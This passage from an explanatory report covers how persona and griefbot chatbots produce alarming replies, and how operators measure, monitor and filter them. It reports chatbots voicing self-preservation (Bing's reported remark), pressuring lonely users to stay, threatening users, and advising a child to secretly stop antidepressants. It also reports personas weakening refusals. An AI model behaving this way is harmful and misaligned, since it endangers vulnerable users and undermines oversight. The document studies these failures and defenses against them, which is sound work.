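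The case shows that a persona can turn a user's losses and worries into a detailed threat that the user acts on. The same thing could happen with a persona based on a real person. A simulation of a dead parent could be more persuasive than Ani, since the user already trusts the parent. The simulation would also be easier to check, because the family can judge whether the parent ever talked that way. One case can't show how often this happens.

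### Pressure on users to stay

A chatbot can also harm someone by making itself hard to leave. In one of Lu and colleagues' test conversations, a simulated user told Qwen about a trauma they were afraid to share with anyone else. Qwen presented itself as a listener who would always be there. When the user said they would never talk to anyone else again, it promised, "I will be with you forever," and did not suggest contacting another person. Llama told a different user that it had never interacted with anyone like them. With capping, both models still offered support but gently encouraged contact with other people.

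A persona chatbot might urge a user to keep talking for several reasons. The source person may have disliked goodbyes. If a mother's letters all ask why her son never stays longer, a simulation of her will ask the same. The operator may have told the model to keep things engaging, as xAI had told Grok before its antisemitic posts. Or the model may be agreeing with a lonely user who doesn't want to stop. The mother's letters make the first kind of reply accurate, but the chatbot can continue all night, long after a real mother would have hung up.

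Short experiments are poor evidence about attachment that develops over weeks. The conversations that Lu and colleagues measured ended by the fifteenth turn. Yun and colleagues' study lasted a month, but it was about how well an AI understood people's values, not about attachment. As a first test, a builder can say goodbye after 5, 50 and 200 messages, many times each, and count the replies that ask the user to stay, say that the character will suffer, or discourage contact with others.

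*DelusionEval* (2026) uses a similar design for 16 behaviours, including claims of a unique connection with the user. It puts up to 400 earlier messages before a test message and measures how the rate of each behaviour changes as the context grows. The builder of a griefbot should also compare its farewells with real ones in the source text. If the mother usually ended her letters by telling her son to go and enjoy himself, a simulation that begs him to stay has drifted.

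### What to log and when to intervene

The operator should log everything needed to rerun each reply, including anything the system has carried over from earlier sessions. Before the user sees a reply, a judge model can score it for fidelity, as in Abdulhai and colleagues' first measure, and for danger, say from 0 to 10. The danger score rises when the character claims to be alive, confirms a fear it can't know about, presses the user to stay, or threatens someone. If danger rises while fidelity falls, the character has drifted, but if fidelity stays high, the description or the source text is probably at fault.

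Some evidence suggests that a running score can help. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tracked delusion-related language over successive turns with GPT-5, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B. Language about being watched or targeted increased with all three models but tended to decrease in the control conversations. Taking the current score into account when generating each reply reduced the increase.

A single score is a poor trigger for anything short of an emergency, because people ask for ghost stories. A running average, $m_t$, gives more weight to recent replies without forgetting the earlier ones:

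$$m_t=0.6\,m_{t-1}+0.4\,s_t$$

where $s_t$ is the danger score of reply $t$ and $m_0=0$. Suppose the system intervenes when $m_t$ reaches 4, or at once if any single reply scores 8 or more. In this invented conversation, a woman talks to a simulation of her late father.

| Turn | What the simulated father's reply does | $s_t$ | $m_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes his first job | 0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | Tells the ghost story she asked for | 6 | 2.4 |
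| 3 | Gives his soup recipe | 0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Says he would have missed her too | 1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | Says he can hear her at night | 4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | Says he also heard the noise she mentioned | 5 | 3.4 |
| 7 | Says somebody is watching the house | 6 | 4.4 |
| 8 | Discusses whom she could ring about the noise | 1 | 3.1 |
| 9 | Talks about his garden | 0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | Says goodbye warmly | 1 | 1.5 |

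Turns 2 and 7 have the same danger score, but only turn 7 pushes the average over the threshold, because the two replies before it had already raised it. The system withholds that reply and sends a plain, out-of-character one saying that the program can't hear the house and has no information about who is outside. It should also delete replies 5 and 6 from the text the model reads next, and from any summary it saves for later sessions, so that the model doesn't keep reading that her father heard the noise.

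The weights and threshold here are arbitrary. To choose working values, the operator runs the scoring on a few hundred old conversations and has people read the flagged ones and a sample of the rest. The threshold is too low if the system flags every ghost story. If readers find a frightened user the system missed, either the threshold is too high or the judge model is failing to detect the danger in the replies.

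## Measuring how often alarming replies occur and judging what they mean

People post a chatbot's strangest replies and ignore the rest. A screenshot of a threat shows that the chatbot can write one, but not whether it does so in one reply out of ten or one out of ten million. To find out, someone has to count the ordinary replies too.

### From one reply to a rate

Suppose each reply has the same probability $p$ of being alarming, and no reply affects another. The chance of at least one alarming reply among $n$ is then

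$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the probability $p$ that a reply is alarming is 1 in 10,000, a user who reads 50 replies has a 0.5% chance of seeing an alarming one, and a journalist who collects 1,000 has a chance of about 10%. A service that sends 200,000 replies a day will send 20 alarming ones a day on average, and eventually somebody will post a screenshot of one. People would also post screenshots from a chatbot that gave alarming replies a hundred times as often, so a screenshot alone doesn't show whether a service is fairly safe or dangerous.

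In practice, some questions are far riskier than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a particular question produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If question $i$ has the probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one alarming reply to $n$ questions becomes

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Much of the total risk often comes from the few questions most likely to get an alarming reply. An average risk of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every question carries that risk, or that one question in 1,000 has a 10% chance of an alarming reply and the others have none. In the second case, the builder of a griefbot might find the question (perhaps "Where are you now?") and deal with it.

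Jones and colleagues use this pattern to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in a small test. They measure each test question's elicitation probability, either by sampling many replies or by reading the model's probabilities for a harmful answer. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of questions. Using 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological instructions to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

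That is impressive for an extrapolation of this size, but an error of a factor of ten either way means that a forecast of 20 alarming replies a day could turn out to be 2 or 200. The method also depends on test questions that resemble the ones users will ask. The models tested were 2024 versions of Claude and their base models, and none were imitating a real person, so a builder should treat such a forecast for a persona chatbot as a rough warning.

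### When a test finds nothing

Suppose a tester collects 3,000 replies and none is alarming. The true rate may still be above zero. Statisticians express this with a 95% upper bound, which is the highest rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time. Here it solves

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.001, or 0.1%. A handy approximation for any clean test is $3/n$. On the service with 200,000 replies a day, 0.1% would mean 200 alarming replies a day, so the clean test is less reassuring than it sounds. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean replies. Even then, the result applies only to the same version of the chatbot and to questions like those in the test.

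The calculation assumes that the replies are independent, and replies from one conversation aren't. They share most of the text that the model reads. Once a simulated husband has confirmed that there is a man in the garden, the next ten replies may mention him too. Thirty calm replies to a user who wants recipes, on the other hand, reveal little about how the chatbot would answer a frightened one. If every conversation has $m$ replies, the number of independent replies that would be equally informative is roughly

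$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between replies in the same conversation, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are all alike. Suppose the 3,000 replies came from 100 conversations of 30 replies each, and $\rho$ is 0.28. They are then worth only about 330 independent replies, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.9%.

A correlation of this size would make the error bars about three times as wide, which is realistic for language models. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for cases in which correcting for repeated sampling of the same question more than tripled the usual standard error. We can't estimate $\rho$ from a test with no alarming replies, because every reply has the same label, so it is safer to count conversations instead of replies. If none of 100 conversations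 contained an alarming reply, the upper bound is about 3% of conversations.

Repeating questions wastes effort when the aim is to find out whether a chatbot gives alarming replies. If only one question in 1,000 can produce an alarming reply, and does so 10% of the time, a tester who asks 6,000 different questions once each has a 45% chance of seeing at least one. A tester who asks 300 questions 20 times each also collects 6,000 replies but has only a 23% chance, because most sets of 300 don't include a question that can produce an alarming reply. Asking varied questions is therefore better for finding alarming replies, though repetition is the right method for explaining one that has already occurred.

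### Scoring the replies

As in the earlier tests, two people with a written rule are the most reliable judges of which replies count as alarming. They should read each reply with the messages before it, because "I'm right behind you" is harmless in a ghost story the user requested but alarming when the user has just said she is afraid to go home.

Readers also notice harms that automatic measures of toxic language miss. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that generated conversations can contain threats and other harms in neutral-looking language. For example, a simulated mother who says "Your sister never really cared about you, but I do" uses no offensive word. Both people and programs can miss harms that develop over many replies when they score each reply separately. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in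 Role-Playing Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its single-turn scoring doesn't measure how a character persuades someone, or makes something harmful seem normal, over a long conversation.

At ten seconds a reply, reading 200,000 replies would take a person about 556 hours, so large services use judge models instead. But when alarming replies are rare, most of the replies that even a good judge model flags are false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of replies are alarming, and the judge flags 90% of those and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so about 92% of its flags would be false alarms.

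| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct. An operator who used the share of flagged replies as the rate of alarming replies would report 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for this. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of alarming replies that it flags, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of harmless replies that it leaves alone. If $\hat p$ is the share of all replies that it flags, the corrected rate is

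$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the example this is $(0.01089+0.99-1)/(0.99+0.90-1)$, which recovers the true rate of 0.1%. Without the correction, the measured rate is too high whenever the true rate is below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$. That threshold is about 9% for this judge, so the uncorrected rate would be too high for almost any chatbot that an operator would consider releasing.

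The operator has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from replies that people have labelled, and when the event is rare, a tiny error in $q_0$ ruins the correction. If the true specificity is 99.0% and the operator estimates 99.1%, the corrected rate is 0.2%, double the true rate. An estimate of 98.9% gives a rate slightly below zero. Measuring the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 40,000 harmless replies labelled by people. Lee and colleagues recommend running a small pilot to find out which kind of label matters more for the precision of the result, then collecting more of that kind, which here would be labels on harmless replies by a wide margin.

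It is quicker to have people read all 1,089 flagged replies, which takes about three hours at the same pace. They would find the 90 that are really alarming, and dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives the correct total of 100. The operator still has to estimate that sensitivity, and can't do so from a random sample of unflagged replies because only about one in 10,000 of those is alarming. The operator can instead run the judge on alarming replies from earlier tests, but those are probably more blatant than the ones that occur in normal use, so the estimate will be too high.

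### Toxicity and the choice of persona

The best-known measurements of how a persona affects offensive replies are out of date because they describe a model from early 2023. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo 90 personas, including 69 public figures such as Muhammad Ali and Winston Churchill. The system prompt told the model to speak exactly like the person and copy their style. They asked it to talk about countries, religions, professions and other subjects and, in a separate test, to complete unfinished phrases. They collected over half a million replies.

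Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1. The researchers also estimated how often the model would answer a request for something toxic instead of refusing. These are the results for the questions about particular subjects.

| Persona | Average toxicity | Probability of answering a toxic request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Nelson Mandela | 0.13 | 0.42 |
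| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Winston Churchill | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Richard Nixon | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Even the Mandela persona answered toxic requests three times as often as the model without a persona, though its average toxicity was barely higher. So a persona can weaken a model's refusals without making its ordinary answers much more toxic. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to six times, corresponds to personas such as "a bad person" and "a terrible person", while the dictators' average was under four times the baseline.

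The scores don't measure how often a user would see such a reply. The researchers mostly asked for "something bad" about a group, and they kept the highest score out of five attempts. When they asked only for "something" about the group, the average score fell to 0.17, although more than 8% of responses still scored above 0.5.

The toxicity scores don't measure likeness to the real person, since nobody compared the Nixon replies with Nixon's speeches and tapes. The model had only a name and an instruction. A persona's toxicity correlated at 0.7 with the probability that a related OpenAI model assigned to the person being "bad", which suggests that the replies partly reflected the person's reputation. A builder who supplies 300 pages of interviews gives the model much better evidence about the person.

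Later work covers other models and other kinds of persona. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) examines persona assignment in Chinese models, and *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) varies personality traits. Even with these studies, the 2023 percentages can't be applied to a current chatbot. An operator who wants to know how a persona affects a current model has to ask it the same questions with and without the persona.

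One newer result seems at first to contradict the old one. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, found that leading models play villains badly. They took 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had models act them in scenes from the books. Other models then marked each inconsistency with the character from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe), and the score was

$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T$$

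where $D$ is the total of these marks, $D_m$ is the largest single one and $T$ is the number of turns the character spoke, which compensates longer dialogues for their extra chances to go wrong. The average was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. Most of the fall came between flawed and selfish characters, before any real villainy was involved.

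The models tended to replace scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into the tower of a paranoid king. GLM-4.6, which scored best on villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a quarrel in which the queen hurled insults and the king threatened to send her back in pieces.

Yi and colleagues blame models' weaker portrayals of villains on safety training, which discourages deceit and selfishness. Part of their evidence is that Claude models, which they describe as strongly aligned, ranked much lower on villains than on general conversation. The explanation is plausible, but their figures for single traits support it only weakly. The average penalty was 3.41 for negative traits and 3.16 for positive ones, a modest difference, and "loyal" characters lost more points than "manipulative" ones at every level where both appeared.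 The judges were also language models, which may judge subtle malice poorly if they write it poorly. The gap between villains and other characters may narrow anyway, since *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* describes a method that makes immoral characters more faithful to their profiles, and warns that people could misuse it.

Both findings can be true, because Deshpande and colleagues measured how nasty the replies were, while Yi and colleagues measured how well they fit the character. A model can become more abusive when it plays a cruel man and still play him badly. If a chatbot imitating a cold, calculating politician starts screaming threats, the threats are probably a fault in the imitation and are no evidence that the politician talked that way in private.

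### Audits of live services

Laboratory tests leave out much of what users meet on a real service, such as characters written by strangers, the company's filters and notifications prompting users to return. In 2025, the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action published *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, which reports an audit of Character.AI that it carried out with another advocacy group, the Heat Initiative. Any Character.AI user can create a character and publish it for others to talk to.

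Adult researchers opened accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they picked ten characters that suited the child's interests and had at least 5,000 interactions. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five minutes. They then continued with the 26 that offered ideas, took up the user's topics and asked questions. In about 50 hours of conversation, they logged 669 harmful replies.

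| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

Several of the characters imitated celebrities, some with close copies of their voices. A character based on the American football player Patrick Mahomes offered marijuana gummies to a user who had said he was 15. When the same user claimed his father wanted an Uzi to shoot up the factory that had fired him, the character called this "definitely understandable". A character based on the podcaster Joe Rogan agreed that women invent rape accusations for money. These replies are evidence about the platform and its models, not about Mahomes or Rogan.

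The audit shows that such replies reached accounts registered to children after the company had announced new safety features for teenagers. The researchers published their transcripts, so anyone can check the examples. In one of the most dangerous, a character from *Star Wars* advised a 13-year-old to stop taking her antidepressants and explained how to hide it from her parents. A separate test by the Consumer Federation of America supports this finding. It reports that two characters eventually supported a user's plan to taper off antidepressants, and that one urged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's. The characters' safeguards also weakened in longer conversations.

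The audit is much weaker evidence about frequency. The report's average of one harmful reply every five minutes isn't based on a count of all replies, so it doesn't show what share were harmful. If a character answered every 30 seconds, 50 hours would contain 6,000 replies, and the 669 harmful ones would be about 11% of them. At one reply a minute, they would be about 22%. The researchers also dropped the less talkative characters after the first round and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. Many of the harmful replies came from the same few dozen conversations, so they aren't 669 independent failures.

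The definition of harm was also broad. It included excessive praise, requests for more time together and claims to be human. Those are reasonable concerns when the user is a child, but most are not threats. Even the 98 replies categorized as violence and harm include talk about drugs and weak responses to something the user had proposed.

Advocacy groups have an interest in striking results, and this one recommends limiting Character.AI to users over 18. That is a good reason to read the transcripts rather than dismiss them. News coverage can also lose important details. The Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report* gives the accounts' ages as 13 to 17, though none of the five children was older than 15.

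To measure how often alarming replies occur, an outside auditor would choose characters at random, weighted by popularity, and send them all the same mix of neutral and leading messages. The auditor would then count every reply and have them rated by people who didn't know which service had produced them. Such an audit could compare two companies fairly, but only the companies themselves can sample the replies that real users see.

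### Whether a threat expresses an intention

Counting how often a chatbot makes threats doesn't show what the threats mean. In early 2023 the Bing chatbot reportedly told a user, Marvin von Hagen, that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and colleagues explain this as role-play. The training text is full of people who say "I", have bodies that can be hurt and want to stay alive, so a model continuing a human-sounding conversation will sometimes write what such a person would say under threat. It can likewise play a rejected lover when the conversation starts to resemble a love triangle.

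On this account, the words don't come from a stable wish to survive. Shanahan and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what the character would be trying to save. It might be the computers, every running copy of the program, or just the one conversation, and the answer could change from one reply to the next.

Regenerating a reply can show that a chatbot is making something up, but it may not expose a chatbot that is playing a deceiver, because the character may repeat the same lie. Shanahan and colleagues suggest comparing separate conversations, since a deceiver has to tell people different stories depending on what they already know. In their example, a dishonest car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A tester who plays both buyers will catch the lie.

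The same trick works on a chatbot that claims to be watching its user. The user, or preferably a friend, can start two new conversations, mention a red car in one and a blue car in the other, and ask who is outside. If the watcher's car is red in the first conversation and blue in the second, the chatbot is building its story from the conversation.

The role-play account is mainly a conceptual argument about base models. Its authors say it is unclear how well the account fits models with further training, in which the distinction between the model and its character may start to break down. They also cite experiments in which some training on human preferences made models more likely to express a wish for self-preservation, so an operator can't assume that the usual assistant training has removed such statements.

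Shanahan and colleagues raise an objection to their own view that matters more in practice. A chatbot that is only playing a vengeful character can still do damage if it can send email, post on social media or use a bank account. They note that a user who has sent real money to a real account would get little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. Suppose a man lets a chatbot that imitates him answer his email. If it threatens to tell his sister what he thinks of her, whether it "means" the threat hardly matters, because its next output could be the message to her. It could also send that message without threatening to first. The operator of a chatbot with tools therefore has to count harmful actions as well as alarming replies, and look for those actions in the record of what the program did.

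### A short triage

Four questions help someone decide how urgently to treat an alarming reply.

To find out whether the chatbot can act, the operator checks which tools and accounts it can use, since its own description of its powers may be invented. If it can act, the operator should disconnect the tools before doing anything else.

Repeating the exchange that produced an alarming reply shows whether other users are likely to get the same reply. A low rate means that few people will see it, but it doesn't reduce the danger to someone who already has.

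**Is it aimed at a real person?** A reply that names a neighbour, a colleague or a company is more concerning than a threat against humanity in general, because it could lead the user to confront them and may be defamatory.

Signs that a user is at risk include believing the reply, having stopped sleeping, mentioning suicide or a weapon, or being a child. Even a text-only chatbot can cause harm by influencing the person reading it.

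Applied to three earlier cases and one invented one, the questions give very different results.

| Reply | Can it act? | Does it recur? | Real target? | User at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The android's "people zoo" line | No | Probably, as a stored line | No | No, the reporter laughed |
| Cameroun's simulation says he is in hell | No | It later said the opposite | No | Possibly, she was grieving and badly frightened |
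| Ani says people are coming to kill Adam Hourican | No sign of it | Unknown, but the plot lasted for weeks | Yes, it named real people and a company | Yes, he went outside with a hammer |
| An invented chatbot with email access threatens to expose a colleague | Yes | Not yet tested | Yes | Unknown |

The last two cases need a person's attention within minutes. Hourican needed somebody to talk to him, and repeating the exchange a hundred times could have waited until he was safe. With the invented chatbot, the operator should cut off its email access, check the outbox, and warn the colleague if anything has gone out.

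## Preventing, stopping and answering for alarming replies

Disconnecting a chatbot's email account limits the damage, but by then somebody has usually read the alarming reply. An operator can act earlier, when choosing the source text, when training the model, or after the model writes a reply but before the user sees it. Early measures require few resources but depend on guessing what people will ask, while later ones can take the actual conversation into account. Nearly all of these measures make the chatbot less like the source person, because they remove something the person said or might have said.

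### Permission

In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) distinguish three people affected by a simulation of the dead: the data donor, whose words go into it; the data recipient, who holds those words after the death; and the service interactant, who talks to the simulation. For example, a man's daughter may hold his phone while his son gets the simulation's messages. According to *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, they propose that a builder must have the donor's explicit consent, given while alive, or at least the permission of the next of kin. The person who will talk to the simulation must also agree, a principle they call mutual consent.

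Asking permission also helps prevent alarming replies. A living novelist can tell the builder which interview she gave while drunk and which subjects she won't discuss. A widow may know that her husband wrote his most savage letters during one bad winter.

An agreement to let a chatbot use someone's voice should state which subjects the chatbot may discuss in that voice, and with whom. The Wall Street Journal tested Meta chatbots that used the voices of John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations*, the chatbots would take part in sexual role-play even with accounts labelled as belonging to minors. Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative, but said it had added safeguards.

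Not opting out is a poor substitute for giving permission. In July 2026, Meta let users generate images based on any adult's public Instagram account unless the owner had opted out. It withdrew the feature within days, after the talent agency CAA and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA objected, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta scraps AI Muse Image feature that scraped Instagram accounts*.

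Asking heirs for permission can make a chatbot less faithful to the person it imitates, since they may agree only to a version that omits his affairs or his politics. The operator should then tell users what the family left out.

### Cleaning the text and citing it

Whatever the method of imitation, the builder first removes private details and either labels or drops misleading passages. Replacing a name with the same stand-in every time, so that a neighbour is always "Tom", preserves relationships that a blank would hide. But removing too much detail makes the imitation vague. A man who talked constantly about his street and his friends won't sound like himself if the chatbot can't name any of them.

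The operator can also require the chatbot to base its claims on the source text. The model cites a retrieved passage by number for every sentence that states a fact or an opinion, and a second model checks whether the passage supports the sentence. The software removes unsupported sentences or replaces them with a statement that the person left no record on the subject. Under this rule, a simulated husband could not say he was in hell, because he would have no passage to cite.

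The citations needn't interrupt the conversation, since users can open them by tapping a sentence. But the chatbot loses much of its ability to speculate, and speculation is often why people want to talk to it. Small talk needs an exemption from the rule. The rule also doesn't block cruel remarks that the person really wrote. It is largely untested in persona chatbots, and the checking model will also make mistakes.

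### Screening training text with persona vectors

Reading every training example is practical for 450 interview answers but not for 40,000 emails. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed ranking training examples with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery.

Lambert describes how to compute one. The builder starts with the name and a short description of a trait, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". A capable language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that suppresses it. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt. For each answer, the software averages the activations over all the tokens at one layer, which gives a list of numbers $a^{(i)}$. The persona vector is the average for the answers that show the trait, $S^+$, minus the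 average for those that don't, $S^-$:

$$v=\frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i\in S^+}a^{(i)}-\frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j\in S^-}a^{(j)}$$

If a layer had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector would be (2, 0). Its second entry is 0 because the average of the second number doesn't vary with the trait.

To screen a training example, the builder compares the answer in the training text, $y$, with the answer $y'$ that the model would have given to the same question $x$. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for this projection difference:

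$$I(x,y)=v^{\top}\left[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\right]$$

Suppose an interviewer asked the novelist about a young rival, and she said she would gladly hold his head under water. Her answer has the activations (2.5, 4), while the model's own polite answer has (0.5, 3). With the vector (2, 0), the score is 5 − 1 = 4. A high score means that learning her answer would push the model far towards the trait. A faster method, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and measures only $v^{\top}a(x,y)$.

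Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by retraining models on four datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, in which half the examples were harmless. They removed the highest-scoring examples, trained again and had a judge model rate how evil the new model was. Removing these examples made the model substantially less evil for every dataset, at least with the best methods. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an evil rating of about 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected examples had a rating about ten times as high.

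Both quick methods became unreliable when the subject of the training text was far removed from the trait. On wrong answers to school mathematics problems, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A slower method, which estimates how training on each example would change the model's parameters, did better. It took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 57 for the vector filter and 142 for the projection difference, not counting a computationally heavy preliminary calculation. The extra time hardly matters for a few hundred interview answers.

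In the most relevant of these results, Kowal and colleagues trained a base model on a public collection of conversations written by people, a small part of it toxic. The model's score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, but its evil score also rose, from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained the base model on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest, it also scored 67 for following instructions, but its evil score was 0.8.

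A model can learn to follow instructions from a small, bland sample, but a builder imitating a person shouldn't expect such a sample to be enough. The safest 5% of the novelist's 450 answers would be about 22 of her most forgettable remarks. It makes more sense to sort the answers by score and have someone read the top fifty, who can then restore the question that provoked an insult, move a passage to retrieval, or delete it.

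Screening also finds only the traits that somebody thought to look for. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues screened the two kinds of training set they had used to teach false facts, one of which caused more misalignment than the other. Of eight persona vectors, only the one for sycophancy distinguished the two sets for every fact, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was detecting the cause of the misalignment or just how they had written the examples. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure can't extract a usable vector for some traits, and argues that persona vectors are better for describing a model's tendencies than for adjusting them.

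### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the parameters. The builder removes the vector when training ends, and ideally the model then doesn't show the trait.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what else this changes. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, trait scores after this training were between 89% and 100%. They tested safety with a standard set of harmful requests, and the table gives results for the strongest steering they tried.

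| Model | Trait taught | Trait score after steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 28% | 8% → 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 60% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70% | 91% → 6% |

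Steering against hallucination left most of the hallucination in place but restored many refusals. Steering against sycophancy had small and inconsistent effects on safety. On the 14-billion-parameter model, unsafe answers rose from 42% to 59% in a second safety test, although the first showed no change. General knowledge and coherence barely changed in any experiment, so a builder who checked only those would have missed everything in the last column. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

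Preventative steering is milder than removing a whole persona subspace or capping activations, but nobody has measured how it affects a chatbot's likeness to a real person. Steering against flattery, for example, might weaken the imitation of a novelist whose flattery of her friends is part of her charm.

### Teaching the model to stay calm with rude users

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, change the training conversations instead, making some of the users blunt and sceptical. The low-agreeableness persona in the title belongs to these users, not to the assistant. The researchers suspected that training on warm conversations weakens safety because the assistants in them are nearly always compliant too, so the model learns warmth and compliance together. With a disagreeable user, the assistant has to stay warm without giving in.

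They first compared ready-made training sets of 1,431 conversations each. This table shows how often each model complied with 300 harmful requests.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary empathetic conversations | Conversations with disagreeable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 75% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 37% | 59% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 90% | 51% |

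In a better-controlled experiment, GPT-4o rewrote one set of conversations in different ways. Making only the users disagreeable recovered much of the safety but little or none of the warmth. When the assistant's replies also became warm and calming, all four models grew warmer and safer than they had been before fine-tuning. The comparison with ordinary warmth training is less decisive, because only three of the eight differences in safety scores (two per model) remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers repeated the experiment with mental-health conversations, five of eight did. General knowledge scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points.

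The scoring is a weakness because a program counted refusals by looking for typical phrases. The paper's example of a safe reply to a request for torture instructions is better than a list of methods, but it isn't much of a refusal. The model says it is really sorry, asks for more detail about the request, and offers to help.

This method is almost the reverse of the sabotage stories that taught GPT-4.1 to give bad advice after an insult. The builder of a persona chatbot could add exchanges in which a rude user still gets a decent answer. But if the builder invents those exchanges, a chatbot that speaks as a novelist famous for her put-downs will become more patient than she ever was. It would be better to ask the novelist to answer some hostile questions herself. If she is dead, the builder can look for interviews in which she kept her temper. No published study has tested any of this on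 a real person's words.

### Filters and supervisors

While a chatbot runs, an input filter checks each user message for signs such as a child's age or a mention of suicide, and an output filter checks each reply before the user sees it. Both are usually classifiers or small language models. The best evidence for these filters comes from tests on dangerous information, not threats. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that input and output filters reduced the success rate of attempts to extract prohibited weapons information from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. A threat from a simulated father is probably harder to detect than a recipe for a nerve agent, because the same words may be harmless in a story.

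A filter's mistakes affect users directly. If the judge model described earlier filtered the service's 200,000 daily replies, it would stop 18 of the 20 alarming ones but also block about 2,000 harmless ones. If a stiff apology replaced each blocked reply, someone who exchanged a hundred messages with their simulated mother would typically get one apology in place of a harmless reply.

It is less disruptive to discard the reply silently and generate another. In the invented example of the crime novelist, 34% of replies to one question were alarming. If the software keeps drawing until the filter accepts a reply, the share that still reaches readers is

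$$\frac{0.34\times0.10}{0.34\times0.10+0.66\times0.99}\approx0.05$$

or about 5%. This assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic, because a filter that misses a certain kind of threat will tend to miss it again. The publisher would still need to fix the cause.

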